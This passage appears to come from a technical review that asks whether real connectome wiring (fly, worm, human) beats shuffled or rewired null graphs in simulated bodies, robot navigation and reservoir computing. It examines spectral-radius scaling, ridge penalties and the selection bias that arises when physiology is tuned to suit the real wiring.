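Steering depends on which side a signal comes from and which side it reaches. Suppose a fly's left antenna detects an odour at strength 0.6 and its right antenna at 0.4, and the fly turns left by the difference, 0.2. If rewiring exchanges the two pathways' targets, the fly turns right by 0.2, away from the odour, and its next correction will also be in the wrong direction. If rewiring mixes the pathways evenly, the difference cancels out and the fly doesn't turn at all. Training the readout might undo the exchange,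 which a fixed readout can't do.

It also matters which muscle a signal reaches. Guan and colleagues drove their leg circuits through a pair of descending neurons that make flies walk, and measured how well the motor neurons for opposing muscles alternated. In the male map, the real wiring scored 0.31 and none of 40 rewired graphs scored above 0.15, though many produced stronger rhythms. A second male fly's nerve cord gave the same ranking with smaller scores.

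The team then changed only the connections onto motor neurons. Swapping inputs between motor neurons for opposing muscles of the same joint pushed the score below zero in both maps, meaning the muscles tended to contract together. Swapping inputs among motor neurons that move the joint in the same direction preserved 81–96% of the score. In the fly, a neuron that excites one muscle group often inhibits the opposing group through an intermediate neuron, and rewiring destroys this arrangement.

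A fixed interface can make the wiring look more important than it is. Minnick and colleagues used the map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training, to control a simulated body. The fly reached 95% of odour sources with the real wiring, compared with 18% after a rewiring that preserved each neuron's number of connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. But the interface included a rule that adjusted turning based on the output of the mushroom body, the memory centre that helps a fly judge whether an odour is attractive.

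Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this system and found that the hand-written rule did the navigating. The network supplied only one number, which indicated whether the odour was attractive. A rewired network that outputs the wrong number will miss the odour sources, however well it might have steered. The real wiring did produce a useful number, but the gap between 95% and 18% is not evidence that it can navigate to an odour.

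Muñoz Arias also ran the female and male maps in simulated bodies and compared them with several kinds of shuffled network. With both maps, sugar made the fly extend its proboscis. The motor neuron responsible kept firing when the shuffle exchanged partners only within a cell type, but stopped when the shuffle mixed types. It also stopped, or nearly stopped, when the shuffle kept every connection but redistributed each neuron's synapse counts among its targets. This reflex therefore depends on which cell types connect and on the synapse counts, but not on the exact partners within a type.

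Neither map could hold the body up or coordinate six legs without an added walking controller. FlyGM walks with a map of the brain alone, so its trained parts probably supply most of the leg coordination. *The digital sphinx* is an extreme example of how much trained parts can do. University of Washington researchers used trained networks to connect a fixed model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body, and the fly walked. They suggested that a random network would have worked equally well but did not test one, and the referees asked for that control.

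FlyGM sends the same signals to every input neuron and learns its decoder through training, so its interface does not favour either wiring by relying on named neurons. But its rewired graph probably has many more direct connections from input to output than the fly's brain, as Park's did. It is unclear whether these connections help or hurt a walking fly, and Jin and colleagues do not report path lengths. A null graph that keeps the boundary connections would show whether the 2–3° advantage comes from the brain's interior. Park cites flybench, a software benchmark that compares the behaviour of whole-connectome simulations with that of shuffled and degree-preserving versions, and the same check would be useful there.

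### Robot navigation

In *FLYNN*, Wang and Chen (2026) trained a recurrent network with the fly brain's wiring to steer a simulated robot by sight. It performed about as well as hand-designed networks of similar size in normal conditions, and better in unfamiliar surroundings. It still worked without any vision, while the hand-designed networks largely failed. But those networks differ from FLYNN in much more than their wiring, so the comparison can't show that the fly's connections caused the robustness.

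In a follow-up study, *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, Mahzarnia and Jamshidi (2026) retrained FLYNN and also built a version with LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. They fed its readings into 37 neurons that detect vibration of the bristles on the fly's head. Their comparison networks included MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, and a recurrent small-world graph with a similar number of neurons. All the networks learned from a conventional path planner, which supplied the correct command for the situations they got into. The table shows how often the robot reached its goal in 500 trials.

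| Network | All sensors working | No cameras | No cameras or LiDAR | Unfamiliar textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring with LiDAR | 96.6% | 64.6% | 45.2% | 58.4% |
| Small-world graph with LiDAR | 88.8% | 53.0% | 36.2% | 7.4% |
| MobileNet with LiDAR | 86.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Fly wiring, built without LiDAR | 95.2% | – | 53.4% | 29.2% |

The fly's wiring did better than the small-world graph in every column, but Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once. Another training run could change the success rates a lot, judging by the two versions of FLYNN without LiDAR. The original succeeded in about 44% of trials without vision and 42% with unfamiliar textures, while the retrained one succeeded in 53% and 29%. Differences in training and testing may explain part of these 9- and 13-point shifts, but they are as large as the fly wiring's lead over the small-world graph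 without cameras.

The lead with unfamiliar textures is much larger, at 51 points, partly because the small-world graph oddly did worse with LiDAR on. It succeeded in 26.8% of trials with LiDAR off and only 7.4% with it on. The 26.8% is still far better than MobileNet's zero, so some of the robustness to new textures doesn't require the fly's wiring.

The small-world graph also lacks the fly's hubs and its routes from sensors to outputs. In the fly network, LiDAR readings from each side enter through neurons on the same side of the head. The small-world graph has no left or right, so the team assigned its 37 input neurons arbitrarily. Repeated training runs with a degree-preserving graph that kept the fly's boundary connections would be a much better test of whether the brain's interior wiring makes a robot robust.

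Some robot controllers use almost none of the wiring. In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) used one ratio from the female map to guide communication between a four-legged robot's limbs and its central controller. The target was to send about 55% of messages from the limbs to the centre and 45% back. With communication limited to a quarter of the full amount, the robot followed commands much better than with two other ways of choosing messages (a score of 0.88, against 0.55 and 0.44). But an even split would have raised the training loss by only about 0.00006, so a 50:50 target would probably have worked just as well. The robot's performance is therefore little evidence that fly wiring helps.

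## Fixed wiring with a trained readout

Many of the simulated flies and robots had large trained parts around the wiring, so it was hard to tell how much the wiring contributed. Reservoir computing reduces this problem by fixing the recurrent network (the reservoir) and training only a linear readout. In *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026) point out that any difference between two reservoirs must then come from structure that was never learned.

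### How a reservoir works

Most studies that use connectomes as reservoirs build an echo state network, in which each neuron's activity is a number between −1 and 1. The activities change at every step according to

x(t+1) = (1 − α) x(t) + α tanh(W x(t) + W_in u(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the list of activities, u(t) is the input, and W holds the fixed weights from the connectome. W_in holds the input weights, which are usually random, and b is a list of biases. The tanh function keeps the activities between −1 and 1, and the leak rate α sets how quickly new activity replaces old.

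The output is y(t) = W_out x(t). To find the readout weights W_out, researchers run the reservoir on training data, record its activities in a table X, and solve for the weights that best turn X into the desired outputs Y. The usual method is ridge regression:

W_out = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The number λ penalises large readout weights. Suppose a reservoir has one neuron with activities of 0.1 and 0.2, and the desired outputs are 0.2 and 0.4. With no penalty, the readout weight is 0.1/0.05 = 2, which fits exactly. With λ at 0.05, the weight is 0.1/(0.05 + 0.05) = 1. In a reservoir with many neurons, the penalty prevents huge weights that amplify tiny differences between neurons, because a readout that relies on those differences often fails on new data.

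A reservoir is useful only if its activity still reflects recent inputs and differs when those inputs differ. *Neuromorphic hierarchical modular reservoirs* calls these properties fading memory and separation. The standard test of memory feeds random numbers into the reservoir and trains a separate readout to recover the input from one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. Memory capacity is the sum of the squared correlations between the recovered and true inputs, and it can never exceed the number of neurons. If the squared correlations are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for the last three inputs and zero for earlier ones, the memory capacity is 1.8.

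How long an input persists depends heavily on the strength of feedback, measured by the spectral radius (the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W). Activity usually fades if the radius is below 1, and can sustain itself or become chaotic if it is above 1. Researchers usually multiply all the weights by a single number to bring the radius near 1.

A reservoir test measures what the fixed weights do with an input. It doesn't measure how well the same wiring would learn if training could change its internal weights, as in the networks that learned addition. In *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026) kept the connections of a 279-neuron worm network and held the spectral radius at 0.97, but used a search algorithm to find better weights. Memory capacity rose from 1.39 to 23.91. A connectome that performs poorly as a reservoir may therefore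 still have a good topology.

Guragain and colleagues also conclude that biological weights are an indispensable starting point, because a search from random weights did no better than the original connectome. But they tried random starts with only one of their four algorithms, the weakest, and limited it to 1,000 evaluations. On the macaque connectome, that algorithm lowered memory capacity from 4.75 to 3.92 even when it started from biological weights.

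### Equal spectral radius, unequal weights

Setting every graph to the same spectral radius can change which graph performs best. For example, two networks could each have two neurons, with every neuron connected only to itself and receiving its own signal. In network A the self-connections have strengths of 4 and 1, and in network B both have a strength of 1. With α at 1 and small activities, each neuron multiplies its activity by the strength of its self-connection at every step.

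| Scaling | Strengths in A | Left after 5 steps in A | Strengths in B | Left after 5 steps in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set to a spectral radius of 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.24 | 77% and under 0.1% | 0.95 and 0.95 | 77% and 77% |
| Both multiplied by 0.2375 | 0.95 and 0.24 | 77% and under 0.1% | 0.24 and 0.24 | Under 0.1% and under 0.1% |

Network B has more memory than network A when both are scaled to the same spectral radius, but less when both are scaled by the same multiplier. The spectral radius depends on the strongest pattern of feedback, so when one connection in A is very strong, scaling A to match B's radius weakens the rest of the network. A connectome with a few strong loops could have less memory than its shuffled version for the same reason.

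### Early results and the choice of radius

The first fly reservoirs seemed to give unusually consistent predictions. In *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network*, Morra and Daley (2022) built a reservoir from the wiring of neurons in the right lateral horn, a region that processes smells, and trained the readout to predict the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal. In four versions of the test, with 50 runs each, the variance of the fly reservoir's error was 24 to 185 times lower than that of a random reservoir. Its average error was significantly lower in two of the four.

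The comparison used only one random reservoir, with a fixed seed, so the 50 runs could not show how much random wirings differ. The team also chose not to tune the spectral radius, arguing that this would alter the topology, but multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the connections unchanged.

*Using Connectome Features to Constrain Echo State Networks* (2022), the pair's second paper, tested a 4,286-neuron fly reservoir on three chaotic time series with different amounts of training data. The fly reservoir had a lower average error than the standard random one in seven of eight tests, but more variance in all eight, so the earlier gain in consistency did not carry over.

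The second paper also tried the random reservoir at lower spectral radii. The table shows the average error on the Mackey–Glass series.

| Training steps | Fly | Random, radius 1 | Random, radius 0.7 | Random, radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 750 | 0.033 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Lowering the radius to 0.3 moved the random reservoir from narrowly losing to winning with 250 training steps, and cut the fly reservoir's lead with 750 steps from about 30% to 13%. Shuffling the fly's weights among its existing connections made little difference on this series (with 750 steps, the error was 0.031, compared with 0.033 unshuffled), so the lead did not depend on which connections were strong.

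Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues (2024) used a stricter null graph in *Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox*, which presents software for using connectomes as reservoirs. They compared a map of connections between human brain regions, averaged over 66 people, with 500 rewired versions that preserved each region's number of connections. Signals entered through regions below the cortex, and the readout used activity in the cortex. At a spectral radius of 1, the real map had significantly greater memory capacity than the rewired versions (p = 0.002, about the smallest value possible with 500 rewired graphs).

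The team repeated the test with maps from four animals, using the radius at which each map's memory capacity peaked. The mouse, rat and macaque maps beat their rewired versions, but the fruit fly's did not (p = 0.11). If the team chose each radius using only the real map, the comparison favoured that map, because the rewired versions may have peaked at a different radius.

Which network performs best can also depend on the spectral radius, even when it is the same for all of them. Bertamini and colleagues describe an earlier study by Suárez's group in which a human connectome outperformed 1,000 rewired networks near a radius of 1, but the rewired networks did better when activity was either more stable or chaotic. The connectome did better in those conditions only if the comparison also penalised long connections.

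Letting each graph use its own best radius avoids choosing a value that happens to suit the connectome, but it compares only the graphs' peak performance. A graph that performs very well in a narrow range of radii could win this comparison and still lose at most shared values. The best radius also depends on the task. In one of the conn2res examples, raising the radius made a reservoir built from a human connectome worse at comparing two signals over time but better at using a cue to choose which comparison to make.

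### Robustness to damage and settings

McAllister, Wade and colleagues (2025) noted in a conference abstract that reservoirs with random weights are unreliable, because their abilities vary widely depending on which weights are drawn. Their later paper, *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* (2026), compares fly-wired reservoirs with random ones of equal sparsity on eight cognitive tasks. The fly-wired networks lost less performance when neurons were removed and when the input or recurrent weights were scaled up or down.

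The proposed cause of the greater robustness is that neurons connect to themselves more in the fly networks than in the random ones. The team showed with theory and simulations that this excess alone is enough to explain the difference. This makes intuitive sense because a self-connection depends on only one neuron, while a loop through three neurons breaks if any of them is lost. The random graphs matched the fly networks only in sparsity, so a useful next control would be a graph that keeps the self-connections and shuffles everything else.

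Self-connections can't explain a similar finding in the worm, because Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) removed them from a *C. elegans* map before turning it into a reservoir of 297 neurons and 3,604 connections. In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, they measured the reservoir's memory capacity and two other general abilities at 96 combinations of spectral radius, leak rate, input strength and bias. Its scores varied relatively little across these settings.

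The scores were also relatively low. Shuffling the worm's weights, its connections or both raised average performance and made performance more sensitive to the settings. The connection shuffle left only about 5% of the original connections in place. It also joined the nerve cells of the worm's throat to the rest of the network, though they are a separate group in this map, and this may have affected the results.

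Scaling may account for much of this trade-off. The worm's original weights have a larger spectral radius than the shuffled ones, so scaling both to the same spectral radius leaves the worm's network with weaker connections, as in network A. When the team replaced every weight with 1 or −1, according to its sign, shuffling had the opposite effect, raising the spectral radius before scaling and lowering both performance and sensitivity.

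The worm's robustness may therefore be partly a side effect of weak feedback. A reservoir that has almost no memory at any setting is also robust, but not useful. Churchland and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the effect of structure from that of scaling. The team also assigned random signs to 1,864 connections that had no clear predicted sign, which adds further uncertainty.

The fly study reports robustness on actual tasks, which is more useful than steady scores on general measures. Comparing the networks' weights after scaling would show whether weaker feedback contributed to this robustness too.

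### Wiring and the placement of strong weights

Degree-preserving rewiring of a weighted connectome changes both which regions connect and which connections are strong. Bertamini and colleagues separated these two changes in maps of the human brain, where a connection's weight is the number of nerve-fibre paths that software traced between two regions in a scan. The maps don't show a connection's direction or whether it is excitatory or inhibitory.

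The usual test scores the real connectome and a set of rewired graphs, then expresses the difference in standard deviations of the rewired graphs' scores. Bertamini and colleagues add a network between the two, with the real connections but with weights reassigned by the same rule as in the rewired graphs. This splits the advantage into two parts:

real − rewired = (real connections with reassigned weights − rewired) + (real − real connections with reassigned weights)

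The first part is the effect of wiring, and the second is the effect of weight placement. If the weights are reassigned at random, the middle score must be averaged over many draws, because a single draw adds about one standard deviation of noise, enough to reverse the sign of the wiring effect for some people.

The study used 200 adult connectomes of 83 regions each. In the task, NARMA-10, the readout must predict a signal that depends on its own last ten values and on products of past inputs. All the reservoirs had a spectral radius of 0.95.

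| How the rewired graphs assign weights | Share of the advantage due to weight placement | Advantage left for wiring |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28% | 0.70 |
| To match each region's total weight closely | 56% | 1.31 |
| Largest weights between the regions with the greatest total weight | 75% | 2.63 |

The last rule concentrates the large weights between a few regions, which raises the spectral radius, so rescaling weakens the whole network. In a sample of five connectomes, the average total weight per region after scaling was 0.263 in these rewired graphs and 0.489 in the real ones. The real connectome then seems far better, partly because scaling leaves it with stronger feedback.

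These percentages changed when the team varied the spectral radius from 0.5 to 1.4 in 20 adults. Weight placement accounted for 5–33% of the advantage under the first rule and 3–91% under the second. At 0.5, the usual test showed no advantage over graphs with randomly assigned weights (0.02) because weight placement masked the wiring effect, which was 0.27. The wiring effect is small in adults but consistent, with 231 of 240 estimates positive.

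Newborn connectomes gave a larger wiring effect, averaging 2.28 over graphs with randomly assigned weights across 524 infants. The length of pregnancy explained less than 2% of the variation in this effect. But the advantage isn't specific to brains. Small-world graphs built with the same size, number of connections, weights and total weight per region beat the newborn connectomes by 0.89 when the comparison graphs had randomly assigned weights. When the comparison graphs matched each region's total weight, the small-world graphs and the connectomes were statistically indistinguishable.

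Replacing more of the small-world graphs' local connections with random ones eventually reduced the effect from 3.18 to 0.08. Tightly linked neighbourhoods with a few shortcuts between them therefore seem enough to help a reservoir on this task. The lead of 0.89 is less certain, because the small-world graphs have more evenly spread connections than the brain maps, and graphs with more even connections tend to score higher.

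The wiring effect also depends on the ridge penalty, λ. In five infants born at term, raising λ from 0.000001 to 1 cut the effect from 2.38 to 0.10 with randomly assigned weights. It was already below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, at a λ of 0.0001. The effect fell much less against graphs that matched each region's total weight. Part of the newborn advantage may therefore come from small differences in activity that only a lightly penalised readout can use.

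Exact wiring also played a limited role in other studies. *Brain connectivity meets reservoir computing* tested connectomes from three primate species, including humans. According to Bertamini and colleagues, the connectomes worked about as well as ordinary random reservoirs, as long as the connections were sufficiently random and varied. *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction* combined fly connections with random weights, and random connections with fly weights, all at the same spectral radius. Bertamini and colleagues report that shuffling the weights on the fly's connections had statistically the same effect as randomising the connections.

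### Images, chess and games

Yu, Qin and colleagues applied the fixed wiring of a fly larva's brain to images and chess in *Biological processing units* (2026). Accuracy alone is hard to interpret on these tasks. A linear classifier does well on handwritten digits by itself, so an image test needs to compare the network with a linear classifier as well as with a rewired version. A chess program can also play better without any change to the wiring if it encodes the board differently or searches ahead.

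The same problem affects the September 2026 demonstrations in which fly-brain models played games. Suppose the game is to keep a paddle level with a ball. If some neurons respond to the ball's height and others to the paddle's, a linear readout can determine which way to move the paddle just by subtracting one signal from the other. A great many recurrent networks would pass on those two signals. A more powerful trained interface can account for even more of the performance, as it may have for the walking fly in *The digital sphinx*.

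The input can also reveal the answer. Bertamini and colleagues found this problem in their own earlier, unpublished work on predicting gameplay, where the model's input included the correct answer from the previous frame. The accuracies they had reported were no better than those from always guessing the most common answer.

To test convincingly whether the fly's specific wiring matters, researchers would train the same readout for the same time on several shuffled versions of that wiring, and also directly on the game's input without a reservoir. If the shuffled networks play as well as the original, the result shows that a readout can learn from fly wiring, but not that the specific wiring is necessary.

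## Varying the physiology that the wiring does not fix

Changing a reservoir's spectral radius can change which wiring performs best. The same can happen with any quantity that a connectome leaves out, such as how excitable each type of cell is, so a modeller's choice of value may determine the result. Liu compared the real wiring of three fly circuits with null graphs in models that made many assumptions about physiology. Some advantages of the real wiring held up in every comparison, but one became a disadvantage when Liu required the physiology to match what biologists know about the cells.

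### Three ways to compare two wirings

Let θ stand for one complete set of guesses about a circuit's physiology. With these guesses, the real wiring scores S_R(θ) and a null graph scores S_N(θ), each averaged over several seeds. Liu distinguishes three comparisons, labelled P1, P2 and P3 in the paper:

- Shared tuning (P1): the modeller adjusts the physiology until the real-wiring model performs the task, then gives the same values to the null graphs. The result is the average of S_R(θ) − S_N(θ) over every θ at which the real-wiring model reaches a pass mark.
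- Separate tuning (P2): each wiring gets its own search. The result is the best S_R minus the best S_N, where "best" means the average of the five highest scores.
- Data-limited tuning (P3): each wiring again gets its own search, but only among values of θ that agree with independent measurements of the animal.

The three can give three different answers. Suppose a circuit has four equally likely physiologies, and the two wirings score as follows:

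| Physiology | Real wiring | Null graph |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both wirings average 0.7 overall. With a pass mark of 0.8, shared tuning keeps only physiologies A and B, where the real wiring averages 0.9 and the null graph 0.7, so the real wiring appears better by 0.2. Under separate tuning, both reach 0.9. If recordings show that the animal's physiology is C or D, the null graph scores 0.4 higher. But in that case the real-wiring model fails a task the animal performs, so the model is probably missing something.

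Shared tuning is common in models that nobody trains. According to Minnick and colleagues, Shiu and colleagues set synapse strength, the only free parameter in their whole-brain simulation, so that sugar input would drive the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. The test of shuffled weights then used the same motor neuron. The unshuffled network succeeded in 100 of 100 runs, and the shuffled networks succeeded in 1 of 100. Tuning alone probably can't explain such a large difference, but a higher synapse strength might have let more of the shuffled networks succeed. Minnick and colleagues later used the published values for both the real and the rewired networks in their odour-tracking fly. Park, by contrast, evolved a separate population for each wiring, which Liu counts as separate tuning.

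### Why shared tuning favours the real wiring

In the table above, B and C are mirror images, and B suits the real wiring as well as C suits the null graph. The pass mark applies only to the real wiring, so the modeller keeps B and discards C. Liu proves that when the wiring makes no difference on average and the modeller selects on the score itself, the real wiring gets a false advantage unless the two wirings always pass or fail together.

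If the scores follow a bell curve, the size of the false advantage is

bias = σ(1 − ρ)λ

Here σ is how much scores vary across physiologies, and ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores. The factor λ is how many standard deviations the passing scores are above the overall mean, on average. It depends on p, the share of physiologies that pass.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. If half of all physiologies pass, λ is about 0.80 and the bias is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.04. If only a tenth pass, λ rises to 1.75 and the bias to about 0.09. The comparison is therefore most misleading for a circuit that works under few physiologies, because the modeller has to search hardest for one that suits the real wiring. If both wirings respond to physiology in nearly the same way, with ρ at 0.9, the bias is under 0.02 even when only a tenth pass.

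Modellers often select on one behaviour and compare wirings on another. The formula then becomes

measured advantage = μ + Cov(X, L) λ / σ_L

where μ is the true advantage, X is the difference between the two wirings' scores, L is the real-wiring model's result on the behaviour used for selection, and σ_L is how much L varies. The covariance can be negative, so selection can also hide an advantage of the real wiring. Shared tuning is only certain to favour the real wiring when the modeller selects on the same score that the comparison uses.

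To check the three comparisons, Liu generated artificial scores with a known effect of wiring and repeated each test 200 times. In the last row of the table, the real wiring helps only under physiologies that the simulated measurements rule out.

| Planted effect of the real wiring | True effect where data allow | Shared | Separate | Data-limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.004 | +0.001 | 0.000 |
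| Always helps | +0.080 | +0.082 | +0.079 | +0.079 |
| Helps only outside the data's limits | −0.045 | +0.028 | +0.023 | −0.004 |

All three comparisons did well in the simpler cases. In the third case, shared and separate tuning both showed an advantage for the real wiring where the animal would have had a disadvantage. Separate tuning correctly found that the real wiring had the higher best score, but that score required a physiology the animal lacks. Data-limited tuning removed the false advantage but recovered less than a tenth of the true disadvantage. The five best physiologies tend to lie at the edge of the permitted range, where the real wiring does comparatively well. Liu therefore treats data-limited tuning as a guide to the direction of an effect, not its size.

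### Labelling a shuffled graph as real

A placebo test measures how much of an advantage comes from the comparison method alone. Liu made ten graphs with the same shuffling procedure, labelled one of them "real", tuned the physiology until that graph worked, and compared it with the other nine. Each graph took a turn as the "real" one, so every pair appeared in both orders and any difference in quality between two graphs cancelled out. Without selection, the average advantage would be exactly zero.

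Liu ran the test on the fly's odour-memory centre, the mushroom body, and on its compass circuit.

| Circuit | What the shuffle changed | Physiologies that passed | False advantage | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body | Which Kenyon cell has which outputs | 45% | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom body | The same, within cell types only | 46% | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Mushroom body | Connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons | 44% | 0.015 | 0.021 |
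| Mushroom body | Connections into Kenyon cells | 46% | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Compass | Links between heading cells and turning cells | 14% | 0.086 | 0.082 |
| Compass | Outputs of inhibitory cells | 10% | 0.184 | 0.147 |

The graph labelled "real" did better in all six tests, and the difference was statistically clear in five. As the formula predicts, this false advantage was small in the mushroom body, where almost half of the physiologies passed, and much larger in the compass, where few did. With separate tuning, the differences were about as large as the random variation between seeds and had no consistent direction.

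The placebo is easy to add to a study that already has several null graphs. It gives a minimum that the real wiring's lead should exceed, though a lead well above that minimum can still depend on unrealistic physiology.

### Learning about odours

In the mushroom body, odour signals reach about 5,000 Kenyon cells, which connect to far fewer output neurons that steer the fly towards or away from an odour. When an odour comes with a reward or punishment, one of two families of dopamine neurons becomes active. The dopamine weakens the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto the output neurons it reaches, which changes how the fly responds to the odour next time.

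Liu built this circuit from FlyWire synapse counts and had it learn 60 odours in sequence, each randomly paired with reward or punishment. The score was the fraction it still classified correctly at the end, so guessing would give 0.5. Liu tried 200 physiologies with ten seeds each, varying seven quantities that the map leaves out, including how many Kenyon cells respond to an odour and how fast synapses weaken. The table shows the real wiring's lead over null graphs, each with one feature of that wiring destroyed.

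| Feature destroyed | Shared | Separate | Data-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets for reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, by shuffling cells across types | +0.091 | +0.093 | −0.092 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, by degree-preserving rewiring | +0.098 | +0.103 | −0.069 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, by shuffling cells within types | +0.019 | +0.002 | +0.038 |

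Keeping reward and punishment dopamine separate helped in every comparison, which makes sense because a circuit that mixes the two signals can't select the right response to weaken. The real-wiring model learned well with 95 of the 200 physiologies, and the real wiring was clearly better than the null graph in 88% of those. None of the 200 favoured the null graph.

The advantage from the Kenyon cells' output wiring was much less robust. It nearly vanished when the shuffle stayed within cell types, so it depends on which types of Kenyon cell contact which output neurons, and hardly at all on individual cells. It also reversed under data-limited tuning. Separate tuning, the usual remedy for unfair comparisons, did not reveal the problem.

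The reversal comes from a single quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ type. In this model, the outputs of α′β′ cells are less useful for the task than those of other types, so the real wiring performs worse as their share rises. The null graphs mix outputs across types, so the share hardly affects their performance. As the share rises, the real wiring therefore goes from outperforming the null graphs to underperforming them.

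These cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. Biologists have reported that they are the most excitable type, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active cells. Liu used this figure as the minimum for data-limited tuning. But the real-wiring model learned well in only 26 of the 105 physiologies above it. A modeller who adjusts the physiology until the model learns will therefore usually end up below the minimum, where the real wiring looks best.

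The size of the reversal depends on the minimum share Liu requires. A minimum of 10% gives a difference of −0.014 for the shuffle across types, and a minimum of 25% gives −0.146. The real wiring had no statistically clear advantage over either null graph that mixes types at any minimum Liu tried. Liu then wrote down four predictions before repeating the experiment with new physiologies, seeds and null graphs. All four held, and the real wiring led by 0.120 under shared tuning and trailed by 0.070 under data-limited tuning. A null graph that exchanged partners only between neighbouring Kenyon cells gave a smaller reversal (−0.031), though it kept about twice as many of the original connections.

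Even before tuning, a model can have physiology that favours the real wiring. In one variant, Liu removed the differences in excitability between Kenyon cell types and let the most strongly driven cells fire, whatever their type. Only 2–8% of the active cells were then α′β′, and the real wiring led by 0.19 under shared tuning.

### When the real-wiring model fails

Imaging now gives a direct estimate of the mix. Liu cites recordings by Chan and colleagues in which an average odour activated about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. FlyWire has 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells of these types, so the α′β′ share of the active cells is

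(917 × 0.30) / (917 × 0.30 + 1,771 × 0.10 + 2,489 × 0.07) ≈ 0.44

This share is far above the range where the real wiring performs better. The imaging figures are approximate, but they would have to be far off for the share to fall to 22%, about where the two wirings perform equally well. For example, 45% of αβ cells would have to respond instead of 10%.

Liu ran the model again at 120 physiologies with shares between 34% and 50%:

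| Wiring | Odours remembered | Physiologies with which the model learned well |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.2% | 1 of 120 |
| Shuffled across types | 57.9% | 34% |
| Rewired | 55.3% | 28% |

Flies with the real wiring learn odours, but the model with that wiring barely beats guessing, so something else in the model must be wrong. The null graphs' better performance is therefore not evidence that a fly would learn better with scrambled connections. Liu suggests that the model may lack a form of inhibition that acts differently on each type of Kenyon cell, that its readout of the output neurons that α′β′ cells contact may be wrong, or that its task may be unlike the conditions in which Chan and colleagues recorded. The original finding of a +0.09 advantage is not valid either, because it came from cell mixes that the imaging rules out.

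A reviewer raised a similar concern about *Odour representations supporting ethology-relevant categorisation and discrimination in the Drosophila mushroom body*, which attributes the way Kenyon cells group odours largely to their input connections. The team adjusted the model cells' thresholds and excitability to fit its recordings. The reviewer warned that this fitting might reproduce the grouping whatever the connections were, and suggested trying a variety of parameters.

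The assumed physiology can also hide a benefit of wiring. In Liu's main model, every dopamine neuron in a family responds equally to a reward or punishment, so exchanging neurons within a family can't make a difference. When Liu let the neurons' responses vary strongly, the real wiring was better in 47% of physiologies. When the responses were nearly equal, there was no clear difference in 94%. A finding of no effect at one setting may therefore not hold at another, and the same is true of a finding of an advantage.

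Liu examined 52 combinations of a claim and an unmeasured quantity. In only two of them could a better measurement of the quantity reverse the claim, and both involved the α′β′ share. For most of the other claims, better measurements would change the size of the advantage but probably not its direction.

### Holding a direction in the dark

In the compass circuit, a cluster of active cells, called a bump, marks the direction the fly is facing. Cells for nearby directions excite each other through intermediate neurons, and inhibitory Δ7 neurons suppress the opposite side of the ring, which keeps the bump in one place. PEN neurons shift the bump when the fly turns. In a real fly the bump persists in darkness, so the circuit must maintain it without visual input.

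Liu modelled 155 of these neurons at 400 physiologies. The real wiring held a bump at 42% of these physiologies. Shuffling the connections to and from PEN cells reduced this to 10%, and shuffling the Δ7 outputs reduced it to 5%. Degree-preserving rewiring never produced a lasting bump. These percentages cover every physiology in the sample, so the selection bias does not affect them. When Liu let neurons swap partners only with near neighbours, the real wiring still had a better memory score at every physiology where its own bump lasted.

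The size of the advantage depended on the comparison. The table shows how much higher the real wiring scored at remembering a direction, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Null graph | Shared tuning | Separate tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole circuit rewired | +0.72 | +0.61 |
| PEN connections shuffled | +0.37 | +0.18 |
| Δ7 outputs shuffled | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Shared tuning roughly doubled the apparent importance of the PEN connections and tripled that of the Δ7 outputs. It also made the Δ7 outputs look more important than the PEN connections, while separate tuning gives the opposite order. There was already evidence of this bias in the placebo test, where a shuffled graph labeled "real" gained a false advantage of 0.18 over other graphs with shuffled Δ7 outputs.

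Liu also tested whether the bump moves correctly as the fly turns. The original score counted any consistent movement as a success, even in the wrong direction. Among shuffled circuits whose bumps moved consistently with turns, about half moved in the correct direction, compared with 86% for the real wiring. Requiring the correct direction roughly doubled the real wiring's lead over the shuffled PEN connections under separate tuning, from 0.35 to 0.69.

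The finding that the real wiring is necessary holds only for the physiology that Liu varied, which was six quantities for the whole circuit. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila trained much more flexible networks, and even those with heavily shuffled wiring could hold a direction. Their activity formed a distorted loop instead of a round ring. The real wiring therefore seems necessary for a lasting bump when cells of the same type behave alike, but a network that can adjust every neuron separately can store a direction in another way.

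### Retraining from a solution that fits the real wiring

In a trained model such as flyvis, shared tuning means giving the null graph parameters that training fitted to the real wiring. Retraining the null graph for a while may not fully correct for this, because Dhiman's experiment had already shown that starting from such parameters can create a large gap. The gap disappeared when all the graphs started from the same random values. Liu worked out how quickly retraining should remove it.

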